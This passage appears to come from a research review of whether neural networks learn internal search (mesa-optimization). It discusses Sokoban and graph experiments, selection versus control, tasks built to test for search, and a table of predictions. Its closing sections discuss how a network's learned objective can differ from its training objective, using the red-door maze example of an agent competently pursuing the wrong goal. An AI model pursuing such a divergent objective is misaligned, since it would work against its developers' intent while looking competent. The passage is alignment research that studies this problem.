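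A lack of steps probably doesn't explain the failures of the network trained only on answers, because it had two rounds of computation per item and the table method needs only one step per item. The network made mostly right choices but few perfect selections, as one would expect from heuristics. But Požgaj and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine what the network computed, so the result supports the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

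In the second stage, a network was given the correct table and only had to read off the answer, but it did worse on large problems when it was also given the items' values. The researchers think training pushed it toward a shortcut based on the values instead of toward using the table. Supplying the results of a search evidently isn't enough to make a network use them.

The post also predicted that transformers would not repeat one clean procedure, because each repetition takes up another layer. This prediction has held up less well. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs repeat one procedure, merging sets of reachable nodes in layer after layer. The Sokoban network also repeats a simple procedure, but it is recurrent, and the post had said that more recurrence would require rethinking its arguments.

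### Control without comparing candidates

A network can steer towards an outcome without comparing any candidates. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, distinguishes between these two kinds of process. A selection process can construct many options, evaluate each one and output the best. A control process gets only one attempt, and everything it does counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly corrects its course using its sensors, probably by applying formulas rather than comparing alternative flight paths.

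Selection and control can also occur together. A chess program controls the course of a game, since it can't take moves back, but it selects each move by search. A thermostat, by contrast, explicitly represents a target temperature but never considers alternative actions. Plants do complicated things to stay alive without an explicit target. Demski thought Hubinger and colleagues were not obviously right to exclude systems like thermostats and plants from their definition of an optimizer.

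In trained networks, this becomes a distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control. A network does mesa-search if it compares candidates when it runs, and mesa-control if it has learned responses that keep pushing events towards some outcome. Vendrov's argument about computation doesn't count against mesa-control, because a correction can take very little computation. Limits on running time wouldn't prevent mesa-control either. An investigator who looked only for competing candidates would miss it, so evidence that a network doesn't search is weak evidence that it has no goals in this looser sense.

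### A task that is itself optimization

A participant in an online forum proposed a task in which a network receives a polynomial P and has to output the number x between 0 and 1 at which P is largest. The network's error is the squared difference between P(x) and the true maximum. The participant couldn't imagine a network doing this well without learning some kind of search or optimization.

Simple polynomials don't require search. A quadratic ax² + bx + c that opens downwards has its peak at −b/2a, so a network could learn that formula, along with a rule for peaks outside the range. Higher-degree polynomials are harder because they can have several peaks. If two peaks at 0.2 and 0.9 are almost equally high, a tiny change in the coefficients can move the right answer from one to the other. A smooth, direct mapping from coefficients to answers would tend to give an answer somewhere in between,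 where the polynomial's value may be low.

But search is very easy here. A network could test 101 fixed points: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The value at a fixed point xᵢ is

P(xᵢ) = a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xᵢ² + …

The powers of xᵢ are fixed, so they can serve as weights, and a single layer can compute all 101 values. Later layers then only have to find the largest. The error also gives partial credit, because it usually falls slightly when x is slightly better. If networks did not learn to search even on this task, there would be little reason to expect them to search on harder ones.

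High accuracy alone wouldn't show that the network had learned to search, because a large network might learn a good approximation to the jumps between peaks. Researchers would have to find where the network's activations represent the function's values at many points, raise one of those values, and see whether the answer moved to that point.

The same participant used another example to ask what a search would look like as weights. Given a whole number n, the task is to find the k below n^0.7 for which k² leaves the largest remainder when divided by n. When n is about a billion, there are about 2.1 million values of k to try, and a network that tested them all in one pass would be enormous. But as k increases, the remainder rises steadily until k² passes a multiple of n, then drops and starts rising again. The best k must be either the last one before a drop or the last one in the range,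 which leaves about 4,100 candidates. A task that appears to require a huge search may therefore need only a small one, once a network has learned the right heuristic.

### Predictions by task feature

The arguments for and against learned optimizers both imply that search should appear where stored answers fail, examining candidates takes little compute, and gradient descent can reach the solution by gradual improvement. The table lists six predictions about mesa-search based on these conditions.

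| Feature and prediction | Reason | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule:** search is likelier if the rule or layout changes with every input | The weights can't store the answer in advance | Trained networks compute fixed parities directly; the Sokoban network, which gets a new level each time, compares paths | Transformers given a new parity in every prompt learned neither search nor a good shortcut | Networks find two hidden bits among a hundred from a short prompt without comparing candidates |
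| **Size:** search is likeliest when there are too many inputs to memorize but few enough candidates to examine | Memorizing is easier on small tasks, and search doesn't fit on huge ones | The Sokoban network can't complete long paths on a 40 × 40 level unless researchers strengthen its weights | Eight-layer networks rarely learned larger graphs, although the search would have fitted | Search appears just as often when a full table of answers fits in the weights |
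| **Lookahead:** networks search further if their training examples require it | Shallow examples reward shallow rules | Networks trained on balanced graphs handled large lookaheads, and those trained on random graphs didn't | Networks learned a cheat on path-star graphs; Blocksworld needs long plans but little search | Networks trained only on shallow examples search as far ahead as the others |
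| **Checking:** search is likelier if testing a candidate is cheap | Every test uses computation that a direct answer could use | The Sokoban network detects blocked paths with simple patterns of weights | Testing 45 pairs of bits is cheap, but transformers didn't learn to do it | Making the tests more expensive, with all else equal, has no effect |
| **Recurrence or writing:** both make longer searches possible, and writing reduces the need for hidden ones | The same weights can examine one candidate after another | The Sokoban network does better with extra steps; language models list and compare moves in writing | Transformers without recurrence learned to merge sets of reachable nodes | One-pass networks of equal size search just as far, with equal training |
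| **Training signal:** search is likelier if partial progress earns credit | Gradient descent needs a path of gradual improvement | Training on the table raised exact knapsack solutions from 38.5% to 90.6% | Written steps for parity led to a direct calculation, not a search | A network learns to search from final answers alone, when partial solutions score no better than guesses |

The prediction about lookahead has the best support because Saparov and colleagues changed only the training graphs. Most of the other comparisons are between networks that differ in several ways.

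Sokoban meets nearly all the conditions. The levels vary, routes merge, walls are easy to detect and the network reuses its layers. The network also gets partial credit, since Taufeeque and colleagues list a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Bush and colleagues found that the network's plans appeared in training at the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation. This fits the prediction about recurrence, but it can't show whether a different network would have learned to search from the same rewards.

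In-context parity also has a changing rule and tests that take little compute, yet transformers failed to learn it. The lack of partial credit is a natural explanation, and hash inversion is a more extreme case of the same problem. But Mamba learned in-context parity from the same kind of feedback, so the architecture must matter too.

A useful experiment would start with a task on which a network has been shown to search, then remove the conditions that favor search one at a time. In Sokoban, for example, researchers could reward only finished levels, or give a nonrecurrent network the same total computation. They would need to test whether the network considers competing paths in each version, because the share of levels solved wouldn't show which networks were searching.

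### Searching for something else

Finding that a network has learned to search doesn't show whether its objective differs from the one its developers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues call the developers' objective the base objective and the network's own objective the mesa-objective. They also define a behavioral objective, the one an observer would infer from the network's actions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so researchers would have to put the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects to tell them apart. An agent that kept going to the red objects would be competently pursuing the wrong objective, but it might do so without any search, having simply learned to turn towards red. An agent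 that searched for a route to the blue door would be an optimizer with the intended objective. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to show that an agent searches and that its objective differs from the intended one.

Researchers have found search in the Sokoban network but have not reported a goal that differs from the reward, although Taufeeque and colleagues say they aim to determine both whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is.

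*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a bias towards straight paths. This bias could reveal a difference between the network's learned objective and its reward, which penalizes steps but not turns. Researchers could test this with levels in which the straighter route takes more steps. A network that consistently chose that route would have a preference that isn't part of its reward.

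Even then, the cause might be poor search rather than a different objective. Giving the network extra time before its first move could help separate the two explanations. If it then switched to the shorter route, the straight one was probably a mistake. If it didn't, it could have either a different objective or a flaw in its search that more time can't correct, and researchers would have to find the part of the network that evaluates paths to know which.
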